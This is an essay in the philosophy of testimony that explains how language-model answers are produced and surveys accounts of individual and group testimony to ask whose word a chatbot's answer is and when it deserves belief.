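# Whose testimony is a language model's answer, and what follows for trust

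## How a model's answer comes about, and what testimony is

In philosophy, testimony is the source of knowledge that people draw on when they learn something from what others say or write. A friend's account of last night's match is testimony, and so is an encyclopedia article. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, and have taken someone's word for it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce sentences that look like testimony, and people use them as testimony, but it is unclear whose word they are taking.

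Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Is moderate drinking good for the heart?" Experts disagree about this. The chatbot returns a fluent, unsigned paragraph, and the user may come to believe that a glass of wine with dinner does no harm. Did anyone tell the user that, and was it reasonable to believe? The answers depend partly on how the chatbot produced the paragraph.

### From training text to an answer

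Pretraining comes first, long before anyone asks a question. Developers have the model predict the next word in a text, then adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word slightly more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early predictions are close to random, but after training on a great deal of text, the model predicts "right", "around" or "back". According to OpenAI, the weights hold patterns rather than copies of the text, but the same page mentions deleting duplicates to reduce the risk of a model repeating its training data, which implies that a model can sometimes reproduce text it was trained on.

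OpenAI describes its data only in broad categories (the public internet, material from partners, and contributions from users, trainers and researchers), so a proper inventory has to come from an open model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the complete training data of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages make up 76.1 percent of it, academic documents 13.6 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent.

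To arrive at that mix, the team began with 252.6 billion web documents and used filters for spam, length, language and the like to remove about 85 percent of them. Removing duplicates then cut the remainder from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The team scored these pages for quality and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In one example they give, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. The score comes from a small classifier that rates text by how closely it resembles certain collections of explanations and chatbot conversations, not by whether it is true. So when a web page about wine and heart disease is used in training, neither its author nor a cardiologist has decided how much it counts.

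Some of the training text has no human author, or only a distant one. Olmo 3 has a shorter second stage of training on about 100 billion tokens, and more than half of these come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, meaning roughly that other models wrote or rewrote the text. OpenAI also reports that it increasingly uses synthetic data.

This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and might follow a question about drinking with three more questions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a model as generally not yet fit for practical use. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard sequence. Developers first train the model further on examples of good answers. People then rank several of its responses to the same prompt, and a second program, the reward model,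 learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the developers adjust the model so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version. An AI judge can replace the human raters, though the model may then pick up the judge's biases. If raters prefer answers on alcohol that mention medication and recommend seeing a doctor, the finished model will tend to write such answers, even if web pages rarely do.

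Post-training can supply nearly all of an answer's content. Chatbots usually deny being conscious when asked, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced the source of that denial. The stock wording was almost absent from the vast pretraining text but common in the small, hand-picked set of example dialogues used later. That answer is therefore hardly the testimony of the people who wrote the web pages used in pretraining.

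In an optional third step, ChatGPT searches the web before answering, either automatically or because the user selects the search tool. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that when the system uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. If the user has switched on memory, saved facts can shape the query, so when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan ones. Two people who type the same question about the heart could therefore trigger different searches. The answer may include citations, which OpenAI warns can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

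Then the model writes the answer one token at a time, picking each partly by chance from several plausible continuations, so the same question can get different answers on different days. The operator's standing instructions, known as a system prompt, also affect the answer at this stage. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects to comparing a human being with a bare model, because the comparison leaves out the training, the system prompt, the search tools, the interface, the users who interpret the output and the organisations that deploy it, all of which influence the output's effects.

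### Recalled, retrieved and derived answers

If the chatbot replies without looking anything up, the answer is recalled from what the model absorbed in training. Owain Evans, in an essay written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were the current models, suggests that such an immediate answer usually repeats what human texts said and does not come from weighing the evidence. He thinks the model gives more weight to texts that are relevant to the question and that resemble sources which led to truthful answers in post-training. The answer would then derive from human sources, but diffusely, since thousands of pages may each have contributed a little. Evans presents these as quick takes, some of them speculative, and concedes that it is inaccurate to treat the answer purely as a vote among texts, because models can do some reasoning without writing it down. The diffuse link to sources creates a practical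 problem, which *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes in passing: it is difficult to trace the provenance of knowledge stored in the weights, meaning the record of which sources it came from and how they shaped it.

A retrieved answer is one that the model composes from documents it has just searched for. Its link to human sources is short because it draws on particular pages, with publishers and dates. The user can open those pages to check whether they support the answer.

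Other answers need not appear in any source. A user who has two drinks a day, each with 14 grams of alcohol, and asks for the weekly total should get 196 grams, whether or not anybody ever wrote that sum down. This is a derived answer, one that the model works out by reasoning or calculation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the difference between recall and derivation in the training data. They took two models from the company Cohere and 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining text, and estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without the document, so they used a statistical approximation called an influence function. For the factual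 questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, but the influential documents did include some showing how to do that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, they often gave the formula or a few lines of code that compute it.

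So the people whose writing shaped a derived answer seem to have contributed a method, and none of them need have asserted the conclusion. The evidence is limited, because the study sampled a small part of the training text, left out post-training data and used easy sums. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that the sample missed rare documents that mattered, partly because it contained worked steps for many of the arithmetic problems, and those steps had little influence.

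In practice, a single answer can mix the three kinds. In a paragraph about alcohol and the heart, a model might recall general background, take a figure from a recent trial that the search found, and add up a weekly dose. Even a single word can leave the reader unsure of its source. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave models a short document and asked them for the capital of France. The models answered "Paris" both when the document stated that Paris was the capital and when it was about snow melting on the hills.

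Recall and derivation overlap too. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that letting a model reason before answering helps it with simple factual questions that need no reasoning. Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the repeated phrase "Let me think", accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2 percent, up from 20.6 percent with no reasoning. The rest of the benefit comes largely from related facts that the model writes down and that lead it to the right one. The model invents some of these related facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. A model can therefore reach a recalled answer through statements that no human source made.

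### What counts as testimony

Philosophers disagree about how much a statement needs to count as testimony. Coady's definition, one of the strict ones, requires three things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. First, the statement must be evidence for what it states, and the speaker must offer it as evidence. Second, the speaker must have the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly. Third, the statement must bear on a disputed or unresolved question and be directed at people who need evidence on it.

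A cardiologist who answers a patient's question about wine meets all of Coady's conditions. For the chatbot, the last condition causes little difficulty as far as the topic goes, because the matter is in dispute and the user wants evidence. The other conditions are harder to apply, because an "offer" of evidence requires someone to make it, and it is not obvious whose competence or credentials are relevant. Coady's conditions also face trouble with human speakers. If a man known for talking nonsense announces that people spontaneously combust all the time, he gives his listeners no evidence that they do, yet he seems to have testified, though badly.

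Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two kinds of testimony. In speaker testimony, a person performs an act of communication and reasonably intends it to convey some information through its content. In hearer testimony, the hearer reasonably takes the act as conveying that information, whatever the speaker intended. For example, a historian can learn from a private diary even though the diarist meant to inform nobody. A user reading a chatbot's answer is much like the historian. But hearer testimony still requires that somebody made an act of communication, and it is unclear whether a model's output is such an act and, if so, whose.

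As a broad working definition, testimony is a statement that someone offers as information, or that a hearer reasonably takes as information, and that the hearer can learn from.

### When a hearer may believe it

Something can be testimony without being worth believing. Reductionism is the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a source reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. For example, a woman has grounds to believe a friend who says he has bought a puppy if, after similar announcements in the past, she visited and saw the animal herself. The view is appealing because it rules out gullibility, such as believing an anonymous blogger just because one has no reason not to. Critics reply that it is too strict, because three-year-olds learn from their parents without having checked how reliable their parents have been.

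According to anti-reductionism, a hearer may believe testimony by default, without positive reasons. In the standard example, a traveller in an unfamiliar country asks a passer-by the way to the hotel and is told that it is three blocks down the road. The traveller knows nothing about the passer-by but still seems entitled to believe the answer. Some reductionists reply that the setting itself gives the traveller some reason to believe it.

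Both sides agree that the entitlement can be lost. A defeater is a reason that removes a belief's warrant, which is whatever makes the belief reasonable to hold. If the passer-by adds that she arrived in town an hour ago and is guessing, the traveller should stop relying on her directions. A defeater can itself be defeated. The traveller may look again and see that she was joking and is wearing the hotel's uniform.

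### Who is speaking, and what makes the statement worth believing

Two questions about the chatbot's paragraph are easy to confuse: who, if anyone, is speaking, and what, if anything, makes the statement worth believing.

There are four possibilities for who is speaking when a model answers. The training authors, the people who wrote the text the model was trained on, may be speaking through it together. This proposal depends on whether a group's testimony must be the testimony of its members (the summative account) or can go beyond anything a member testifies to (the non-summative account). The company that builds and runs the model may be speaking, with the chatbot as something like its spokesperson. The model may itself be a speaker, or there may be no speaker. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes a position close to this last one, that a model inherits the products of human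 testimony without the standing of someone who testifies.

Settling on one of these would not settle the other question. A thermometer's reading can deserve belief although nobody is speaking. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from Sanford Goldberg in which Fred, whom Wilma knows to be reliable, tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first case Fred knows this, while in the second he has made the story up, for the first time in his life, and it happens to be true. Wilma hears the same sentence from the same speaker and has the same grounds for trust, but she seems to gain knowledge only in the first case. A user who reads a correct answer about wine may be in either position, depending on how the model arrived at it.

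## How groups of people testify

People often learn things from groups, such as a weather bureau that issues a forecast, a commission of inquiry that publishes its findings, or a team of scientists that co-authors a paper. Readers take the group's word for what it reports, although individuals do all the speaking and typing. Here too, one can ask who is speaking and, separately, what makes the statement worth believing.

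Townsend (2021), in *The Epistemology of Collective Testimony*, uses one example to compare the main accounts of how groups testify. In July 2014 Benedicte Bjørnland, speaking for the Norwegian Police Service, announced a serious and credible threat of a terrorist attack within days. A viewer who believed the announcement would ordinarily come to know of the threat. Townsend invents several backstories for the announcement and asks whether the viewer would still know of the threat in each case.

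Townsend defines testimony more narrowly than the working definition above. He takes testifying to be telling somebody something, which means addressing a particular person or audience and inviting them to take one's word for it. A bus passenger who overhears two strangers discussing a chess result may learn who won, but they have not told her, because they were not addressing her.

### The summative account

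On the summative account, a group's testimony expresses its members' views. Townsend traces this account to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a group can speak by authorising someone to state what most of its members think. The account gives a simple reason why a group can deserve belief. On a common view of individual testimony, a hearer gains knowledge when the speaker sincerely reports a belief that she formed competently. A spokesperson who faithfully reports members' competently formed beliefs would give the hearer knowledge in much the same way. On this account, the Norwegian viewer learns of the threat because people in the police know of it.

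In Townsend's first backstory, the police service issues a warning that none of its members believes as a whole. Its policy is to warn the public if and only if a threat is serious, credible and imminent, and it assigns each judgement to a different expert. Expert A finds the threat serious, Expert B finds it credible and Expert C finds it imminent, so the policy requires a warning. The experts disagree about matters outside their own remits, but each accepts a colleague's authority to settle them for the service. A might privately doubt that the threat is credible, B that it is imminent and C that it is serious. Bjørnland has no settled opinion on any of the three questions.

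If the summative account were right, the announcement would have no credentials, because it expresses nobody's competent belief. Townsend finds this implausible, since the service divided the work sensibly and the best-placed person made each judgement. A defender of the account could reply that an expert who really accepts a colleague's authority would come to share the colleague's judgement, so someone would believe the whole claim. But the cases described below are harder for the account, because in them no member has even considered what the group asserts.

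### Tollefsen's non-summative account

Deborah Tollefsen concluded in 2007 that at least sometimes the group itself testifies. Tollefsen (2009), in *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony*, took the question to the online encyclopedia, asking whether an entry is a collection of statements by individual editors or the testimony of Wikipedia itself. Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, sets out the definition that Tollefsen proposed. A group testifies to a claim if and only if it makes an act of communication that meets these conditions:

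1. The group reasonably intends to convey the claim, at least partly through the content of the act.
2. Either a spokesperson or a written document conveys the claim.
3. If there is a spokesperson, the group does not object to her making the claim on its behalf. If the group intends a specific person to make it, it intends her to, and she believes that she knows this.
4. The spokesperson makes the claim for the reasons given in condition 3.
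5. If there is a document, the group does not object to the way the document conveys the claim.
6. The group conveys the claim in the right social and normative context.
7. When it does so, others take the group to have given its assurance that the claim is true.

The definition covers when a group testifies, but not when a hearer should believe it. Tollefsen thinks the ordinary reductionist account of when to believe a person also applies to groups. Hearers generalise about how credible various groups are, just as they do about people, and these generalisations can supply the positive reasons that reductionists ask for. She also thinks that anyone who relies on another's word presupposes that the other has a steady mind. A group can steady its mind by deliberating until it has a position to express, as a panel of American geneticists did in 1956 when it negotiated a single report despite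 its disagreements.

Townsend takes this to mean that a group's testimony gets its credentials from a competent belief held by the group itself, though he concedes that Tollefsen does not explicitly discuss the claim. He also thinks she tacitly relies on joint acceptance, a widespread theory that a group believes something when its members openly let it stand as the group's view, even if they don't believe it individually.

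In Townsend's second backstory, the police service faces severe budget cuts that would put many officers out of work, but the government would drop the cuts if the country seemed to be under threat. When a threat arrives, the relevant members agree to let it stand as the service's view that the threat is serious, credible and imminent, and the service announces this. By the standards of joint acceptance, the service is sincere, because it announces what it believes. It is also competent by those standards, because any reason that favours letting a view stand as the group's can be a good one, including solidarity, politeness or money. Yet the viewer has no good reason to believe the announcement, because the service did not base its view on evidence about terrorists.

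Tollefsen accepts that groups may need closer monitoring than individuals do. Townsend replies that monitoring would not help, because even a group that forms its beliefs properly and reports them honestly may give its audience no reason to believe it. This objection depends on the joint acceptance theory of group belief. Lackey uses a similar case against that theory. She argues that the group is plainly lying, so a theory on which it believes what it says must be wrong. A non-summativist who required a group's beliefs to respond to evidence could agree with Lackey and escape Townsend's objection.

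### Two ways for a group to speak

Lackey agrees with Tollefsen that groups themselves can speak, but thinks her definition gives spokespersons too small a role. She distinguishes two kinds of group assertion (she uses "assertion" and "testimony" interchangeably here).

In coordinated group assertion, members coordinate their individual acts so that they all reasonably intend to convey something together. One example is a tour group stranded on a desert island whose members work together to form the words "We Need Help" in the sand. Researchers who compose a sentence jointly in an online document also assert it as a group, but if each of them writes a different part of an article, the result is a collection of individual assertions.

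The second kind, which she calls authority-based, is far more common. A group asserts something in this way if and only if a spokesperson reasonably intends to convey the information through the content of what they communicate, has the authority to convey information on that range of topics, and acts in virtue of their authority as the group's representative. If a tobacco company's spokesperson admits to his wife on holiday that the company ignored evidence about smoking, he speaks only for himself, because he is talking to her as her husband.

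Spokespersons usually have some freedom over what they say, since they have to answer questions on the spot. Lackey imagines that the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and tells them that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, a reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X. Nobody at the company has ever heard of disease X, but the spokesperson answers that smoking does not cause it. Lackey holds that Philip Morris has asserted this. The case counts against the summative account, because no member has any view about disease X. It also counts against Tollefsen's first condition, unless a group can intend something that none of its members intends.

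Lackey also rejects the conditions that a group testifies only if it doesn't object to the statement. A group can't object in advance to a statement it hasn't seen, and if a later objection counted, a company facing lawsuits could make it true that it had never testified. She also doesn't think a group testifies only if others believe it has given its assurance. If jurors distrust a company's spokesperson because of a conflict of interest, the company has still testified.

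### Where a spokesperson's authority comes from

Kirk Ludwig holds that a person is a spokesperson only if the group and its audience accept her as one, just as a banknote is currency only if people agree to treat it as currency. Lackey replies with the example of a police chief in a sexist community who has the sole power to choose a spokesperson and appoints a woman, Jane. The public refuses to listen to her, and the other officers reject the appointment. Lackey argues that Jane still speaks for the department because the rules gave the chief the power to appoint her. If acceptance were necessary, prejudice could stop a woman from being a spokesperson, not just stop people from listening to her.

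Lackey thinks that the authority to speak for a group can arise in many ways. An academic department may vote to give it to its chair, and a monarch may inherit it. It can also arise because nobody objects. On the first day of a university protest, a protester called Mary speaks only for herself when she tells reporters what the protesters want. If she keeps doing so and none of the others objects, at some point her statements become the group's. This authority is a matter of fact and need not be legitimate, so rebels who seize power may come to speak for a country. Sometimes two people each have a claim to it, such as a king whom everyone has taken to speak for the country and a queen who has that role by law. They then have to resolve the conflict before anyone can say what the nation has asserted.

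A group can assert something that every member insists was a mistake, because a spokesperson who gets the group's position wrong still speaks for it if she is acting as its representative. Suppose two authorized spokespersons for Philip Morris both state at a press conference that smoking causes emphysema. One didn't pay attention at board meetings and thinks she is giving the company's position. She is a bad spokesperson, but the assertion is still the company's, and the company has to retract it. The other, whom Lackey calls a rogue spokesperson, wants to expose the company. She isn't acting as its representative, so the assertion is her own and the company can disavow it.

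Lackey denies that the spokesperson is the one asserting in these cases. Someone who makes an assertion ought to know it, or at least have good reason to believe it, whereas a spokesperson's job is to convey what best reflects the group's view. A department chair who argues to the administration for a hiring plan she thinks foolish is not being insincere, and if someone challenges the plan, the department has to answer. Lackey thinks this division of roles is possible because speaking, unlike believing, is something one person can authorise another to do on her behalf. A client, for example, can have a lawyer speak, or even lie, for her.

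### The statement view

Lackey holds that the group itself speaks, but she explicitly separates the question of who speaks from the question of why testimony deserves belief. She answers the second with the statement view, which says that testimony deserves belief when the statement itself is reliable, whatever the speaker, in this case the group, believes.

Lackey first argued for this view with individual speakers. In one of her examples, a creationist teacher follows the curriculum and teaches her pupils a fact about evolution that she rejects. The pupils come to know the fact, though the teacher does not. They know it because her statement is reliable, they understand and believe it, and they have no undefeated reason to doubt it. Lackey adds that a hearer needs at least enough positive reasons to make accepting the statement not irrational.

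In a 2014 paper she extended the view to groups with an example that Townsend retells. Sam is a spokesperson for the UN Population Commission but not a member of it. Sam compiles data that members submit, and may combine their data and draw straightforward inferences. Sam compares the historical birth rate of Latinos in the United States with the latest figures and states that the rate is rising. No member believes this, because no member has seen the two sets of figures together. A reader can still learn it from the commission's statement, because Sam's way of working reliably produces true statements.

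Lackey leaves open how to measure reliability. It could depend on how often statements by people in Sam's role turn out to be true, how good Sam's own record is, or whether Sam is a careful and honest inquirer. These measures could give different results. If Sam is scrupulous but her predecessors were careless, her statement looks reliable by her own record but unreliable by the record of people in her role.

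The statement view gives plausible results for both of Townsend's backstories to the police announcement. In one, the division of work among the experts makes the announcement reliable even though no member believes it. In the other, the scheme to avoid budget cuts makes it unreliable, whether or not the service counts as believing it.

A statement can be informative without being the group's assertion. In a footnote to *Group Assertion*, Lackey imagines a committee whose three members each upload a piece of information to an automated system. The system combines the three pieces and publishes a report that presents a conclusion as the committee's view, although no member is aware of that conclusion. Lackey denies that the committee has asserted it, except in an extended sense, because nobody intends to convey it. Readers learn it from the system instead. She adds that the members could learn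 the conclusion by reading the report, which would be odd if the report were their own assertion. This second reason seems weak, because members of the Population Commission could also learn about the birth rate from Sam. The difference between the cases has to be that Sam intends to convey what she states.

### The leaked email

Townsend admits that the statement view can't be faulted as an account of how to acquire knowledge, but he objects that it treats a speaker like a thermometer. In his third backstory, the law requires the police to consult the prime minister before making any threat public. The police chief emails the prime minister's office about a serious, credible and imminent threat, and someone leaks the email to the press. The prime minister and newspaper readers can both come to know of the threat. But the police told only the prime minister, so in Townsend's view only she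 gains testimonial knowledge, the kind that comes from believing a speaker who has addressed you.

On the statement view there is no such difference, because the email is equally reliable for everyone who reads it. This would probably not trouble Lackey, since her definition of testimony covers statements that people overhear. Townsend acknowledges that his objection is only as strong as the case for treating testimonial knowledge as a distinctive kind, a case he has not made. Both readers know about the threat, so the disagreement is partly about what to call their knowledge. Miranda Fricker's account brings out a practical side of the disagreement, about who is entitled to complain to the police if the email turns out to be false.

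### The trust view

Fricker's *Group Testimony?* (2012) begins by distinguishing an informant from a source of information. If a friend comes home from a match with a sunburned nose, his nose is a source of information about the weather. His words are also a source of information if someone upstairs overhears him grumbling to himself about forgetting sun cream. He becomes an informant only when he tells a listener something in response to her need to know. By telling her, he accepts responsibility for her belief, and if she trusts him, they have made what Fricker calls a deal of trust.

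Such a deal can be recognised by the kind of blame that follows when it fails. In an example Fricker takes from Annette Baier, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he overslept, they would be inconvenienced but not wronged. But a neighbour who asked Kant the time and got a careless or dishonest answer could feel betrayed. The same distinction applies when Earl eavesdrops on Ben telling Kate that their boss is having an affair. If Ben is lying, Kate and Earl both have grounds for resentment, but only Kate can complain that he betrayed her trust.

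Lackey had argued that such commitments add nothing to a hearer's reasons for belief. Untrustworthy speakers can give assurances too, so an assurance alone is no reason to think a statement true. If the hearer also needs background reasons to think the speaker competent and sincere, those reasons already justify belief and the assurance is superfluous. Fricker accepts much of this. She says that Kate and Earl may have equally strong warrant, and that an assurance can't make up for doubts about a speaker's competence or honesty. A dentist who starts up the drill and adds that he really is qualified would only make his patient more doubtful. But where trust is already reasonable, she thinks the speaker's commitment supplies a further reason to believe, different in kind from evidence.

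To extend this to groups, Fricker borrows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint commitment. People are jointly committed when each expresses willingness to do something together as a body, and all of them know this. The others can then justifiably rebuke anyone who simply stops doing their part. Fricker proposes that a group becomes a testifier at least partly through its members' joint commitment to being trustworthy about some range of questions. The members make this commitment to one another, so the group must still make a separate one to its audience, but she thinks a body held together by commitments is well suited to making it.

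Her example is a committee that the government appoints to inform the public about the health risks of certain food additives. Its members commit themselves to trustworthiness by taking the job. When a citizen reads the report and trusts it, the committee and the citizen have a deal. If food companies later turn out to have bribed some members, the committee has betrayed the citizen.

Lackey objects that this confuses testifying with testifying well. Philip Morris testified that smoking was safe, whether or not its members had committed themselves to trustworthiness, and it could hardly be responsible for lying if it had not testified. Lackey also objects to Fricker's weaker claim that groups with a joint commitment are especially suited to relations of trust, because she thinks those relations characterise good testimony at best.

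### Townsend's defence of the trust view

Townsend prefers the trust view because it fits all three of his police cases without requiring the group or its members to believe what the group announces. When the experts divide the work, the police make a credible commitment because they have a sound procedure and would face heavy blame for a false alarm. When the police are trying to save their budget, their motives undermine the commitment, even if the group still believes what it announces. After the leak, the public can gain knowledge from the email but has no deal with the police, so people can be disappointed in the police but not betrayed by them.

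Townsend also considers the objection that liability to blame may not make speakers reliable, since drivers are liable to fines for speeding and still speed when they expect to get away with it. He replies that a speeding driver does not betray anyone in particular, whereas a speaker owes the truth to the person she addresses. He cites studies in which people were more likely to follow medical treatment, buy healthier food or recycle after they had promised or pledged to. Because these studies concern individuals' personal commitments, they provide little evidence about whether a police service or a company responds to blame in the same way. Townsend himself treats the effect of such commitments as an empirical question.

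Townsend's version of the trust view is also bolder than Fricker's. He credits her with explaining why hearers may believe testimony by default, but Fricker says in her own paper that the speaker's commitment gives a good reason for belief only where the hearer already has enough background reason for trust. In the budget case, Townsend's version seems to entitle the viewer to believe an announcement that can't give her knowledge, until the scheme comes to light and her default entitlement lapses. Fricker's version would require her to have background reasons to trust the police from the start.

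### Whether groups need trust at all

In a 2017 chapter that Townsend discusses, Katherine Hawley doubts that groups need an account of this kind. She suggests that they may lack the capacities needed to invite trust. A group produces statements through internal mechanisms, and a hearer only needs to ask whether those mechanisms tend to produce true ones. Hawley keeps the richer notion of trust for individuals. She thinks that assessing a friend only for reliability would have an ethical drawback, but she sees no real drawback, ethical or epistemological, in assessing a committee that way.

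Townsend calls such a divided theory inelegant, though he allows that it may be right. Paul Faulkner gives some independent support to Hawley's side in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge* (2018), where he argues that people seldom have a personal relationship with a group that testifies. He contrasts the food committee with the navigation team of the warship USS *Palau*, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied before satellite positioning. Every three minutes during an approach to port, the team took bearings on three landmarks and measured the depth of the water, and its head reported the ship's position to the captain. The team was answering the captain's own need, so he could feel betrayed if it did the work carelessly. A citizen who reads the food committee's report is one of many anonymous readers. Corruption in the committee may make her indignant, but Faulkner doubts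 that she would feel personally betrayed. Fricker had allowed for testimony addressed to the public at large, so she and Faulkner disagree about whether a general address can create a personal obligation.

### Access to the justification

Faulkner, though, thinks that some claims require not just reliability but a particular kind of evidence, which often only a group can produce. John Hardwig's example, well known among philosophers, is a physics experiment on charm particles that took ninety-nine physicists, none of whom could set out all the grounds for the published result. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or the community as a whole is the knower.

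Faulkner rejects both options by separating the justification for a claim from anyone's belief in it. On his account, a claim is collective knowledge when evidence and argument of the appropriate kind support it and the group has access to that support. This does not require a group mind. He imagines a Dr N who publishes a discovery that everyone ignores. Dr N and the paper's reviewers die, and no one alive believes the result or has heard of it. Someone who later finds the article in a library can still learn the result from it. The group has access to the support because the article is on the shelf and some of its members know enough theory to understand it.

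Faulkner argues against the statement view using Arthur Eddington's test of general relativity during a solar eclipse in 1919. In Faulkner's account, Eddington discarded eighteen photographic plates that would have turned the result against the theory, and *The New York Times* then reported the theory as confirmed. Faulkner compares this with the same report after a genuinely successful experiment. Since the theory is true in both cases, Faulkner argues, the two reports are equally reliable, yet only readers of the second get their belief from proper evidence. Lackey could reply that the first report was not reliable at all, because discarding unfavorable plates would have led to a report of success even if the theory had been false. Whether the example works therefore depends on how to measure reliability, which is unsettled.

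Even so, Faulkner's account directs attention to what a reliable statement is based on. The bearings and calculations ultimately explain the captain's knowledge of the ship's position, and the data that Sam compiled explain the reader's knowledge of the birth rate. Faulkner sets aside, as a separate question, when a hearer should accept a group's word in the first place, though his own view is that she needs some positive reason, such as a journal's reputation. Faulkner (2022) returns to this answer in *Collective and extended knowledge* and presents it as a commonplace shift of perspective, largely compatible with an epistemology centred on individuals.

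The accounts also differ over which evidence defeats a belief based on a group's testimony. Under all of them, evidence that the claim is false defeats the belief. But each account makes the group's testimony depend on a different condition, and evidence that this condition isn't met also removes the warrant for the belief.

| Account | Who speaks | What earns belief | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
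| Summative account | Some or all of the members, if necessary through a spokesperson | Members' competent beliefs, faithfully reported | Evidence that the members do not hold the view, or formed it badly |
| Non-summative account (Tollefsen) | The group itself | The group's stable, competent view, together with the hearer's reasons to think the group credible | Evidence that the group is insincere, unstable or not credible |
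| Statement view (Lackey) | The group itself, through coordinated acts or a spokesperson | A reliable statement, whatever the group believes | Evidence that the way the group produces its statements is unreliable |
| Trust view (Fricker, defended by Townsend) | The group, as a body committed to trustworthiness | A credible commitment to the audience, for which the group is open to blame; for Fricker, also background reasons for trust | Evidence of bribery, ulterior motives or incompetence |
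| Reliability for groups only (Hawley) | The group produces the statement, but may be unable to invite trust | Internal mechanisms that tend to produce true statements | Evidence that the mechanisms tend to produce false ones |
| Collective justification (Faulkner) | The group, with no need for a group that knows | Appropriate evidence and argument to which the group has access, and a positive reason to accept its word | Evidence that the support is missing, flawed or selectively reported |

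## The view that the training authors speak through the model

The training authors are the largest group that might be speaking when a chatbot answers. The case that they are speaking is strongest when the model recalls its answer. In one of Owain Evans's examples, a user asks GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model, whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and the model answers "No" without writing any reasoning. Evans is confident that the model has not evaluated the proof, and he suspects that it answers this way because Wikipedia and similar sources do. The model can give a justification if the user then asks for one, but that justification did not produce the answer.

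Evans points out that many people are in the same position, able to state the theorem without having been through the proof. When one of them tells a friend that the theorem is true, the friend relies on mathematicians, through a go-between who adds nothing. A chatbot's user seems to rely on the same mathematicians. If they had all written that the theorem was still open, the model would very probably have answered differently.

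### Models as a cultural technology

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, the Berkeley psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) class language models with writing, print, libraries and internet search as cultural technologies, which give people access to what others have written. They argue that it is a mistake to treat a model as an individual agent and then debate how intelligent it is. Their theory separates truth-seeking from transmission. A person seeks the truth by forming a picture of the world, testing it against evidence and revising it. Transmission passes a picture faithfully from one person to another, whether or not it fits the world, and they think models help people do this. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. For example, a pupil's correct exam answer may show understanding, or only a good memory for what the teacher said.

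To separate them, Yiu and her colleagues set problems such as how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, and offered a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. People associate the lid with coffee, but only the plant pot helps. Asked which object goes best with the usual tool, children aged three to seven chose the associated object 88.4 percent of the time and adults 84.9 percent, and the language models did almost as well. Asked what would solve the problem, children chose the useful object 85.2 percent of the time and adults 95.7 percent. The models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo and an early Claude, did much worse and again favoured the lid. These were the models of 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it illustrates the theory. The models could reproduce associations that people had already put into words, but struggled when those associations didn't supply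 the answer.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) widened the theory in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing, through the technology, with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's outputs. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, writes on his website that models are less like minds than like a new form of information retrieval. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which he wrote with Farrell, calls it a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, draws on the theory of knowledge to reach a related conclusion, that models have no reflective grounds of their own for what they produce but reliably pass on information that people have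 already justified.

Knowing where an answer's content comes from doesn't settle who testifies, and the theory's own comparisons support different conclusions. A reader who borrows a book about heart disease from a library gets its author's testimony, and the library only makes it available. But Farrell and colleagues also compare models to markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and according to the theory, such summaries both depend on and go beyond what individuals know. No trader asserts the price to the person who reads it in the newspaper. The training authors may be speaking through a model if it resembles a library, but if it resembles a market, they have only influenced its output.

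### The comparison with Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a useful intermediate case, since thousands of people write it and readers consult it as a single source. Ross reports in *Philosophers analyze Wikipedia as a knowledge source* that Tollefsen concluded some entries might be group testimony, particularly "mature" ones that represent the consensus of many editors and reflect the community's norms. She thought other entries were better seen as their main authors' individual testimony. In her view, readers of an entry are trusting a system rather than a person. Even where an entry is group testimony, she regarded Wikipedia as an immature source whose claims need the careful scrutiny that people give to a child's.

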